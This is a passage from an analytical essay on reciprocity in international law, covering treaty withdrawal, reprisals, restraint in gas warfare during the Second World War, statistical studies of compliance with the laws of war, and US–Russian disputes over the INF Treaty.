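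A notice period protects the other parties less when a state can prepare for withdrawal while still complying with the treaty. A party to the NPT can lawfully enrich uranium under inspection. If it could then build a bomb in less than the three-month notice period, the others might run out of time to respond before its withdrawal took effect. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and revived it in January 2003. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no state had previously used a withdrawal clause to leave a modern multilateral arms control agreement. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for its earlier breaches, but in North Korea's case this gave the other parties only a legal claim.

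### Where the law forbids a response in kind

Under Article 60(5), the right to suspend does not cover rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. If A murders prisoners of war, B may not suspend its duty to protect the prisoners it holds, who did not commit A's crime. The conference that drafted the Convention added this paragraph by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The International Law Commission warned that if states could reply only in kind, the one willing to commit the worst outrages would have the advantage.

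A reprisal, in the modern sense, is an otherwise unlawful act in war that aims to make an enemy obey the law again. It must meet strict conditions, which include government authorisation and stopping once the enemy complies, according to *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds proportionality, and classes an attack that fails the conditions as revenge. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards reprisals against the wounded, prisoners, civilians and civilian property as always prohibited.

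Some military powers have not fully accepted that list. Much of the protection for civilians in enemy territory comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians with measures it otherwise forbids.

The argument for allowing reprisals is that armies at war have few other ways to punish a violation. But false alarms are most likely in wartime, and each side can honestly believe that the other bombed civilians first. A ban on reprisals limits the harm from such errors but removes the most direct deterrent. Many governments kept that deterrent for poison gas. They joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war, only with a reservation that freed them from the ban towards an enemy that used gas first.

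## Did the fear of retaliation prevent gas warfare in the Second World War?

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, but it does not stop states from making or storing them. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, explains that the protocol has no provisions for verification because it is a rule of warfare and not an arms control agreement. The ban binds the parties only towards each other, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), so it does not protect a state that has not joined.

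The reservations that many governments attached turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first, backed by a threat of reciprocity. Governments at the time called answering gas with gas "retaliation in kind". France's 1926 reservation also freed France from the ban when fighting an enemy whose allies failed to respect the Protocol. Most of these governments have since withdrawn their reservations, because later treaties ban chemical and biological weapons under any circumstances.

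All the main belligerents of the Second World War except Japan and the United States had ratified the Protocol, according to SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare. Britain and Germany renewed their promises in September 1939, and Hitler told the German parliament that Germany would answer poison gas with poison gas. At the end of that year no major belligerent was ready to use gas first, but each suspected that its enemies were. By 1945 they had stockpiled far more gas than armies had used in the whole of the First World War. Apart from a few isolated incidents, Germany and its enemies did not use gas against each other in battle, and neither did Japan and the Western Allies.

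### Threats and accidents, 1939 to 1943

The first incident came within weeks of the outbreak of war, when Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, killing and injuring several German soldiers. As Legro (1994) recounts in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered this. General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.

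Britain probably came closest to breaking its promise in 1940. SIPRI cites some evidence that Britain would have used gas first if Germany had landed troops, even though Germany had four times as many bombers to retaliate with.

In the spring of 1942 the Soviet government feared a German gas attack. Churchill promised Stalin in a telegram of 9 April that he would warn Germany publicly (Churchill Archives Centre catalogue, 1942), and he broadcast the warning on 10 May. He said Britain would treat unprovoked use of gas against its Soviet ally exactly as if Germany had used it against Britain, and would use its air power to carry gas warfare "far and wide against military objectives in Germany". The promise alarmed the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of Britain's armed forces, because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, and a false alarm in Russia could have started a gas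 war over Britain. German radio replied that Germany would keep its pledge, according to the newspaper report *Gas Warfare* a year later.

President Roosevelt made a similar threat on China's behalf in June 1942, promising "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan continued to use gas there (Roosevelt 1942, *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). Japan continued, and the United States did not respond with gas. When Churchill repeated his warning to Germany in April 1943, Roosevelt at first saw no useful purpose in adding to it, according to a State Department adviser's note (Dunn 1943, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*). But in June he promised that any Axis use of gas would bring the fullest possible retaliation against military targets throughout the attacker's territory, and declared that the United States would in no circumstances use gas first. Berlin radio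 denied any plan to use gas and accused the Allies of preparing an alibi for using it themselves (Evening Post 1943, *German Repudiation*).

Germany had developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. The Allies had nothing comparable, and had no confirmed intelligence of the German agents until they captured some in April 1945. But German experts could not believe that the Allies lacked nerve agents. According to an often-repeated story that SIPRI relates, they noticed that American publications no longer mentioned research on insecticides, and concluded that the Americans had discovered nerve agents too. The Americans were in fact hiding their work on DDT. The mistake made the Allied threat look worse than it was, but the truth might not have changed Germany's decision not to use gas, because Allied bombers could still have done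 terrible damage to German cities with older gases.

Two accidents in late 1943 could have ended the restraint. In October a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most of whom suffocated in the fires. The condition of the bodies led the Germans to assume at first that Britain had dropped gas, and they were preparing a response when post-mortem examinations showed otherwise. In December German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to answer a German gas attack. Legro reports that some 1,000 civilians died at Bari, along with soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. The Allies censored medical reports and, when they could no longer hide the accident, prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

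### Why nobody used gas in 1944 and 1945

The Normandy landings of June 1944 gave Germany its best opportunity to use gas. General Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, later wrote that gas had a good chance of succeeding there. The American general Omar Bradley thought that even a little gas on Omaha Beach would have made the Allies lose their foothold. If Germany used gas, the Allies planned to send two raids of 400 bombers, loaded entirely with gas, against German cities within 48 hours. SIPRI concludes that the prospect of such retaliation deterred Germany, which had lost command of the air and had too few masks for its civilians. Germany was also short of fuel and of protective equipment for its troops, which gave it further reasons to hold back.

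The prospect of the same landings had earlier discouraged the Allies from using gas, because Britain had more to lose than to gain if both sides used it. Rear-Admiral Buzzard, who sat on the British committee that considered the question in 1943, recalled that adding gas to the bombing of Germany would not have been decisive, but that German gas on the beaches would have been.

In July 1944, with German flying bombs landing on London, Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff to study whether Britain should use gas against Germany, and he brushed aside moral objections. Later that month, planners argued in a memorandum that gas might help if the Allied offensive stalled in Italy or France. The Chiefs of Staff, led by the air force, opposed using it. They did not want gas to take the place of explosive and incendiary bombs, which they considered well tried.

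Some German leaders pressed to use gas as defeat approached. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified that Goebbels, Ley and Bormann wanted to use nerve agents in the autumn of 1944, and Goebbels demanded it again after the destruction of Dresden in February 1945. At one conference, Hitler hinted at using gas against Soviet troops, but nobody supported him and he dropped the subject. The evidence that he authorised gas in the last months of the war is inconclusive.

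Japan had moved away from gas earlier. In February 1944 it declared that it would not use gas if the Allies also refrained, and that summer it withdrew its gas stocks from forward areas so that no local commander could provoke an American response. The army asked to use gas in the battle for the Mariana Islands, but General Tojo, the prime minister, refused.

By mid-1945 the United States had much less reason to fear retaliation, because Germany had surrendered and Japan could not bomb American cities. The Protocol did not bind the United States, and Roosevelt, who hated gas, had died in April. Japanese troops were fighting from caves, where gas might have saved many American lives. In a June poll, 40 percent of respondents favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, continued to present gas as an option to his colleagues while they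 planned to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu in November.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, never asked President Truman whether to use gas. Their forces would have needed about 1.1 million gas bombs in the first month of a gas war but had 248,000 in the Pacific. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, opposed using gas, which he regarded as barbarous. American intelligence also overestimated Japan's stocks and feared that Japan would gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. The Joint Chiefs ordered more gas bombs in June but did not give priority to shipping them. In July the United States tested an atomic bomb, and the war ended before the planned invasion of Japan.

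### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Ethiopia joined that year, so the ban applied between them. Italian aircraft still attacked Ethiopian troops and communication centres with mustard gas. The Ethiopians had no gas to retaliate with and almost no protection against it. SIPRI thinks it more likely that gas shortened a war Italy would have won anyway than that it decided the war, as some writers have argued. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they did not stop the gas attacks.

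Japan used gas in China from 1937 to 1945. The Chinese government claimed 889 incidents before 1939, and appealed to the League of Nations in 1937 and 1938. After fighting at Ichang in October 1941, China reported 1,600 gas casualties, including 600 dead, and an American officer investigated. Japanese officers later admitted using irritant gases, which they considered lawful, but denied using deadlier ones. Many independent reports contradict them. Prosecution after the war was not much of a deterrent either. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* records that the Tokyo war crimes trials held nobody legally responsible for gas warfare.

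*Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on the history blog Far Outliers, reports that Emperor Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China in July 1940, but that the army's chief of staff expressly forbade it a year later, when troops entered southern French Indochina. This was probably because Western states could have retaliated with gas. The post is a secondary account that infers the motive, but the inference fits Japan's approval rules, which let the Army General Staff authorise gas against China but required the emperor's approval to use it against Western powers.

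The use of gas in Ethiopia and China is ambiguous evidence for the deterrence explanation. Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers could not retaliate with gas, but they also lacked masks and protective clothing, so gas worked much better against them than it would have against a European army. Italy and Japan might have made the same choices if they had considered only battlefield results and ignored the risk of retaliation.

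Soviet partisans behind German lines offer a better test. Many hid in caves and bunkers, where Ochsner thought gas would have been effective. The partisans could not have retaliated in kind, but the Soviet Union and its allies could. Ochsner wrote that the German command rejected using gas against them because it would have given the Allies an excuse to use gas against German armies everywhere, and perhaps against German cities. If his account is accurate, the fear of retaliation restrained Germany even where gas would have been useful.

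### Did the threat matter more than the armies' own doubts?

Other German testimony supports him. Speer told the Nuremberg court that all sensible army people thought gas warfare insane, because Allied air superiority would have brought catastrophe on unprotected German cities. Göring told interrogators that Germany would have gassed England if the Allies had used gas against Japan. Defendants and defeated generals had reasons to make themselves look prudent, but some of Germany's wartime decisions are harder to dismiss. Germany kept its gas stocks inside its own borders so that no local commander could use them without permission, although this would have delayed its response to an Allied attack.

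Frederic Brown, who studied American gas policy from 1919 to 1945, put less weight on this fear. According to SIPRI, he concluded that a more important reason was that the armed forces had never accepted gas as a standard weapon. Its effects depended on the weather, it required bulky protective equipment, and it complicated supply and command. Germany's early campaigns relied on speed, and gas would have slowed its own troops. Brown's best evidence comes from 1945, when the main American fears of retaliation had gone but the bombs, trained troops and shipping were still not in place.

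His explanation works less well for Normandy, where Germany had a large supply of gas and its chemical commander expected gas to help. Lack of preparation is also partly an effect of deterrence, because a government that expects damaging retaliation has less reason to use scarce steel and shipping for gas weapons it does not intend to be the first to use.

Legro also looks inside the armed forces, but he focuses on their culture, meaning their beliefs about the best way to fight. He compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also condemned before the war. At the start of the war, Britain and Germany wanted to limit all three, and each could retaliate in kind, but only the restraint on gas lasted. If mutual deterrence were enough to preserve restraint, the limits on submarines and bombing should have lasted too.

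The armed forces' cultures shaped how they reacted to accidents, which explains why bombing escalated and gas warfare did not. The British air force believed that bombing could win wars, so when German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain treated the attack as deliberate and bombed Berlin. The British and German armies disliked gas, so they ignored or hid incidents that could have justified using it. In 1941 German commanders received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen, and took no action. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. An Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident, though this story rests on the later recollection of a British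 official.

In Legro's summary of seven British and German cases, his cultural explanation correctly predicts every outcome. However, he chose and classified the cases himself, and he did not compare his explanation with one in which a calculating state holds back because it fears retaliation. He set that explanation aside because he was asking why accidents did not escalate, not why governments did not deliberately order gas attacks. Fear could also have produced the same reactions to accidents, since a government that dreads a gas war has good reason to believe that an incident was accidental. According to a review quoted by the publisher of Legro's later book, the origins of military preferences remain unexplained. If an army disliked gas because it remembered how the enemy had retaliated in the previous war, its culture already included a fear of retaliation.

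Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that a moral prohibition was also necessary for the restraint. The taboo could work without making gas unthinkable, because it made using gas a political decision that leaders had to justify, when commanders might otherwise have treated gas like any other ammunition. The American record fits this argument well. A 1934 order had authorised gas from the start of any war, but by the end of 1942 even retaliation with gas needed the president's approval. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, which seems no more humane than gas, but some officials considered only gas illegitimate.

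Price can explain Ethiopia and China by saying that the taboo mainly protected peoples whom the attackers regarded as civilised. The Protocol's preamble cites the opinion of "the civilized world". But the German state murdered vast numbers of people with gas in extermination camps, so revulsion at gas can hardly explain its restraint in battle. American forces in France were willing to use irritant gas grenades against French civilians but not against German soldiers. A moral taboo should have protected the civilians at least as well, whereas fear of retaliation would protect only the soldiers.

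The table sets out what each explanation would lead us to expect in the cases that best separate them.

| Case | Fear of a reply | Unprepared forces | Military culture | Moral taboo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan in China | Use | Use, since Chinese troops lacked masks | Unclear | Restraint, unless it covers only "civilised" enemies | Gas used |
| British bombing of cities, 1940 | Restraint | Unclear | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation |
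| Germany at Normandy, 1944 | Restraint | Unclear, since it had gas but lacked protective equipment | Restraint | Weak restraint | No gas |
| Germany, spring 1945 | Use, if leaders had nothing left to lose | Restraint | Restraint | Weak restraint | No gas |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Weak restraint | Delay | Restraint | Restraint | No gas before the war ended |

Germany's restraint in the spring of 1945 is hard to explain by deterrence. In the repeated game, a player with no future cooperation to lose should cheat, and Hitler's government was about to disappear. But Hitler needed other people to carry out an order to use gas. They could expect to outlive the regime, and they had families in the cities that the Allies would have attacked. Speer testified that he had diverted raw materials away from the gas factories. The threat of retaliation may therefore have still restrained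 officials and officers when it no longer restrained some of their leaders.

Fear of retaliation probably explains why Germany did not use gas at Normandy and why Japan fought the United States differently from China. It does not adequately explain American restraint in 1945, for which the lack of supplies, Leahy's opposition and the arrival of the atomic bomb are more convincing reasons. The fear also worked partly because most commanders expected to gain little from gas, so a smaller expected loss was enough to prevent a breach. The British air force expected much more from bombing cities, and the prospect of German bombs on London did not stop it. In 1940, when the British government faced invasion and expected a large gain from gas, it seems to have been ready to break its promise despite the threat of German retaliation.

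## Does reciprocity restrain armies in other wars?

Poison gas is only one weapon, and most of the evidence about it comes from a single war. The political scientist James Morrow looked for reciprocity across many wars and rules in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He expanded the study into a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). A draft of that book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), contains detailed tables.

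Each case in his data is one state's conduct towards one enemy under one set of rules. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are therefore separate cases. The data cover only wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion in China, at the start of the twentieth century, to the Gulf War of 1991. Belanger, who reused the data in *Fear, Hope, and War* (2014), counts 48 wars and 222 such pairings of a state with an enemy.

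The rules cover nine areas: declarations of war, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. Morrow leaves declarations of war out of his main analysis because a state makes that choice only once and its enemy has nothing to reciprocate.

Morrow and his assistants searched histories and newspapers for violations, then rated how grave and how frequent they were. He combined the two ratings into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, meaning no reported violations, and 32 percent showed high compliance, meaning only minor or infrequent ones. Another 21 percent showed low compliance, where major violations were common but the rule still had some force. The remaining 6 percent showed noncompliance, where the rule had no force.

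### How closely does one army's conduct follow its enemy's?

The percentages below come from Morrow's count of 1,066 cases. (The total is larger because it includes cases where he had evidence about only one side and assumed typical conduct by the other.)

| Enemy's compliance | State complies fully | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
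| Low | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| None | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

States rarely kept a rule fully when their enemy ignored it, but only a fifth of them violated it as badly as the enemy did. Morrow concludes that the process is not tit-for-tat. He also lists 16 cases in which one side behaved far better than the other. In about half of them, the better-behaved side had little means of responding in kind, as when North Korea faced American bombing. Most of the others concern wounded enemies. For example, American-led forces in Korea and Vietnam continued to treat them well.

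Similar conduct by two armies does not prove reciprocity, since a savage war might brutalise both. Morrow's regressions therefore control for the intensity of the war, the two sides' relative power, their political systems and the area of law. They also use a technique meant to separate the effect of state A's conduct on state B's from the reverse effect. The two sides' conduct is still linked after these adjustments. When both states have ratified the relevant treaty, an enemy's shift from full compliance to none lowers a state's own compliance by roughly one level.

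The timing of violations also fits reciprocity. Morrow estimates a 15 percent chance that a state will violate a given rule in the first month of a war. Once its enemy has violated the rule, the chance that it will do the same within a month is 95 percent, and most of these second violations come within five days. Some may not be responses, because two armies that take their first prisoners in the same battle may both mistreat them that week. Morrow accepts that the dates do not show retaliation. He could not collect a full sequence of violations for each war, and his compliance ratings each cover a whole war.

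Armies also seem to respond to an enemy's conduct within the same field, such as the treatment of prisoners. Morrow checked whether unusually bad conduct by one side in one field went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy in another, such as the treatment of civilians. Five of the 28 correlations passed a lenient statistical test, and about three would have passed by chance. In two of the five, worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by the other.

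Belanger suggests a reason to comply that does not depend on the enemy's response. He finds that states which complied more than their enemies tended to get better results from their wars, in every field except armistices. One possible reason is that soldiers surrender more readily to an army that treats prisoners well. But an army that is winning may also find it easier to behave well. And if compliance helped regardless of the enemy's conduct, we would expect more states to have kept the rules against enemies that ignored them.

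### What does ratification add?

States complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, and in 39 percent of other cases. Morrow explains the small difference by how joint ratification changes each side's expectations. Each state can expect the other to comply as long as it does so itself, and to respond if it does not. Ratification should therefore deter some first violations but make the response harsher when deterrence fails, so the two effects partly cancel out in the average.

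His regressions support this. When both sides had ratified, a state's response to violations was about 26 to 43 percent stronger than when neither had, and more than twice as strong as when only the responding state had. Democracies that had ratified also showed more restraint, whatever the enemy had done. For other governments, ratification made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do so too.

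The raw tables are less persuasive. The average gap between the two sides' conduct was 0.50 of a level whether both had ratified or neither had, and 0.66 when only one had.

For gas, armistices and conduct at sea, full compliance by both sides was no more common among pairs of enemies that had both ratified the relevant treaty (57 percent) than among those where neither had (24 of 39 pairs, or 62 percent). Including bombing lowers the second figure to 37 percent and makes ratification appear to help, but all 80 bombing pairs fall in that group because no treaty on bombing from the air has ever entered into force. This does not refute Morrow's regressions, which allow for differences between fields, but his claim depends mostly on them. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a generally admiring review of the book, Chilton complains that even readers with statistical training will struggle to follow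 how Morrow tests each hypothesis.

Ratification may also show which states already intend to comply, without constraining them. Japan never ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and later treated its prisoners terribly. Morrow accepts that this screening is part of how ratification works. If so, governments learn less from a ratification once almost every state has ratified, and Chilton notes that 196 countries have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

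### Why do armies keep some rules better than others?

In Morrow's regressions, compliance is best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those protecting civilians. The table follows this ranking. Its last column shows the gap between the two sides' levels of compliance when at least one of them broke the rules.

| Field | Who can break the rule | Pairs of enemies with a violation by either side | Average gap in those pairs |
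|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Governments and high command | 23% | 1.04 |
| Armistices | Local commanders | 62% | 0.48 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 76% | 0.95 |
| Bombing from the air | Pilots and their commanders | 75% | 0.82 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 97% | 0.38 |
| The wounded | Any soldier | 97% | 0.63 |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 93% | 0.68 |
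| Civilians | Any soldier | 98% | 0.70 |

Morrow explains the ranking by who can commit each violation. A soldier cannot use gas unless his superiors issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. If A's soldiers kill prisoners against orders, B cannot easily tell whether the killings were A's policy. If B retaliates, it may be punishing A for something A did not order, which is the false-alarm problem of the repeated game. If B does not respond, A has little reason to discipline its troops.

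Soldiers also break rules to protect themselves. Suppose an enemy raises a white flag. If a soldier shoots him, the soldier loses 1 unit, because he hates doing it. If he holds his fire and the surrender is a trick, he loses 3 units. He will shoot once he believes that more than one surrender in three is false. In the Pacific, some Japanese soldiers used white flags to lure Americans into the open, and American troops responded by ignoring the flags and no longer taking prisoners. In Morrow's data, their conduct looks the same as reciprocity, even though they were not trying to enforce the rule.

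The ranking fits this explanation, but gas's good compliance record comes partly from how Morrow coded it. He assumed that any state could have acquired chemical or biological weapons, and he recorded full compliance wherever specialist histories mentioned no use. Many states that had no gas, and may not have wanted any, therefore count as having complied.

Government control also does not make the two sides behave more alike once one of them has broken a rule. Their conduct differs most over gas, largely because states used it against enemies that could not respond in kind, as Italy did in Ethiopia. This is consistent with deterrence, but it means that the areas under central control have a good record mainly because of cases where nobody broke the rule, and fear of a response is only one possible reason why nobody did.

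The worst conduct was usually deliberate. When individual soldiers committed the violations, their state reached high compliance in 67 percent of cases and fell to noncompliance in 1 percent. When the violations were state policy, compliance was high in 42 percent of cases and the state fell to noncompliance in 20 percent. States also responded to violations by individuals at least as strongly as to violations by governments. Morrow suggests that a response may persuade a government to discipline its soldiers but will rarely change a policy it has chosen.

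A government in full control may still break a rule if it expects to come out ahead after the enemy responds. Posner's *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* describes such a rule as a law that puts one side at a disadvantage. France interned 45,000 enemy civilians in August 1914, when far fewer French citizens were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Israel destroyed 29 Syrian aircraft early in the 1982 Lebanon war without losing any, and could then bomb with little fear of being bombed in return. Morrow examined 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations early in a war although his statistical model predicted restraint. He judges that in at least 11 of them the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated.

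He also expected that when a rule broke down late in a war, the winning side would usually be the one that broke it, because it had less to fear from a response. But the violator was not clearly winning in any of the nine late breakdowns he found, and in five of them neither side had the upper hand.

German prison camps show both the strength and the limits of reciprocity. According to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's book, about 4 percent of Germany's Western prisoners died in the Second World War, compared with 57 percent of its Soviet prisoners, more than three million people. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But Morrow dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, so it can hardly have been a response to Soviet treatment of Germans. Nazi racial policy explains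 it better. The treatment of Western prisoners is stronger evidence for reciprocity, because the same government restrained itself towards enemies that had promised to treat German prisoners well. "Any soldier" also seems too simple a label for this field, because governments run the camps, even though individual soldiers decide whether to accept a surrender.

### Do treaties protect civilians?

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied how many civilians each side deliberately killed in the wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than states which had not. The result also held for democracies, for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty, and when they excluded the two world wars.

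How and why states fought did matter. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims such as conquest. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production.

Much of the apparent conflict with Morrow arises because the two studies address different questions. Valentino and colleagues tested whether members of a treaty killed fewer civilians. Morrow's main claim is that joint ratification makes each side's conduct depend more on the other's. Both could be right, because responding more strongly to the other side's conduct prevents killing in some cases and adds to it in others. Morrow's regressions also combine eight fields, and compliance is worst in the treatment of civilians, so a treaty effect in other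 fields might not appear in a study of civilian deaths.

The measures differ too. Morrow's lowest level of compliance covers any army that committed major violations on a massive scale, whether it killed thousands of civilians or millions. A death count separates those cases but omits looting, internment and other abuses that a treaty might reduce without saving many lives.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on the effect of joint ratification. In the four fields where any soldier can break the rules, Morrow's tables show better conduct when both sides had ratified. The two sides' combined score averaged 4.4 when both had ratified and 5.1 when neither had, on a scale from 2 (both comply fully) to 8. Civilians make up a large share of those cases, yet Valentino and colleagues find that joint ratification did not benefit them. The improvement may be mostly in the treatment of prisoners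 and the wounded, whose own armies can retaliate for them. Applying Morrow's test of reciprocity to civilian deaths alone would help settle this.

The findings of Valentino and colleagues also weaken Morrow's explanation for why civilians fare so badly. Indiscipline can account for much looting and murder, but if deliberate killing varies with a government's strategy and aims, the largest massacres are mainly a matter of policy. Reciprocity often does little to prevent them, because the victims usually cannot strike back and their government may be unable or unwilling to kill the other side's civilians in return. Some victims do not belong to the enemy state. During the First World War Turkey massacred Armenians, many of them its own subjects, and Russia, which was recruiting Armenian soldiers, did not respond in kind.

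## What happened when parties to the INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties answered alleged breaches in kind?

Reciprocity has had a poor record in arms control since 2007, though it ought to have a better chance there than in war because governments in peacetime have longer to check a suspicion than armies in battle. The United States and Russia had disputes over four treaties, and in each dispute at least one of them withdrew some of its cooperation in response to the other's actions. None of the four treaties returned to full operation. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in 2026. Russia has left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), and most of the other parties have suspended it. The Open Skies Treaty continues without either the United States or Russia.

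### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty barred nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so when the United States later suspected a breach, it had no right to inspect.

The suspicion concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had concealed it. The INF treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a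 banned range.

According to the United States, Russia began the tests in 2008. Washington told Congress about them in late 2011, raised them with Russia from May 2013 and briefed its NATO allies in January 2014, according to SIPRI. In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared Russia in violation of the treaty, and President Obama wrote to Putin about it (PBS, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile*, 2014). But the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that the department neither described the missile nor cited its evidence. Withholding these details may have protected American sources, but it also let Russia reply that it did not know which missile Washington meant.

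An American official publicly named the 9M729 in November 2017. Russia then accepted that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 the Russian Defence Ministry showed foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's container. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at a parked launcher.

Russia's most serious counter-charge concerned an American missile-defence base in Romania, which opened in 2016. Russia said the base's Mk 41 launchers were banned because American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher. The United States replied that the base lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. Russia also argued that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the target rockets used in American missile-defence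 tests were in fact banned missiles. The United States answered that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return after their missions, and that the treaty allowed such target rockets.

The complaint about Romania had some substance, because nobody outside the base could see that the software was missing. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a Mk 41 launcher on land to fire a cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said that this launcher differed from the Romanian ones. The test showed that this type of launcher could be adapted to fire such missiles, but not that the United States had adapted any while the treaty was in force.

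The case against Russia looks stronger. NATO's members jointly endorsed the American finding in December 2018, although several of them badly wanted to save the treaty. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making these claims, but it also has missile wreckage to support them.

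For more than four years after its public finding, the United States did not respond in kind. It asked Russia to return to compliance and called meetings of the treaty's joint commission. Reif reports in *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* that the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, promised in June 2015 that Russia would gain no significant military advantage from the violation. In December 2017 Washington put export restrictions on two Russian companies and began research on a ground-launched missile of its own. The treaty permitted research but not flight tests.

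President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. At talks in January the Americans demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and let them verify the destruction. Russia was willing to display the missile but not to scrap it. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Putin announced a "mirror" response the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

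### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

Putin also promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO did not find this promise credible because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In December 2021, Putin instead proposed that neither country place such missiles, even on its own territory, where they could strike the other's. Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* compares the two versions.

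The pledge was explicitly reciprocal, as its restraint would lapse when the other side's did. In April 2024 the United States sent a Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July it announced plans to station such missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile.

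On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry declared the moratorium over. It complained that Russia's initiatives "have not met reciprocity" (as translated in Pavliuk, 2025, *Russia lifts ban on mid- and short-range missile deployment*) and pointed to American deployments under way in Europe and Asia. The ministry also cited the plans for Germany, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia needed such methods to cool "overheated heads" in some NATO capitals (quoted in Komersant Ukrainian, *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*). If he meant it, Moscow still hoped to change Western plans, as well as acknowledging that the bargain had failed.

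Tensions had not eased by February 2026, when the American under secretary of state for arms control told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that American missiles of the ranges the INF Treaty had banned were near deployment. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) reproduces his speech.

### The CFE Treaty

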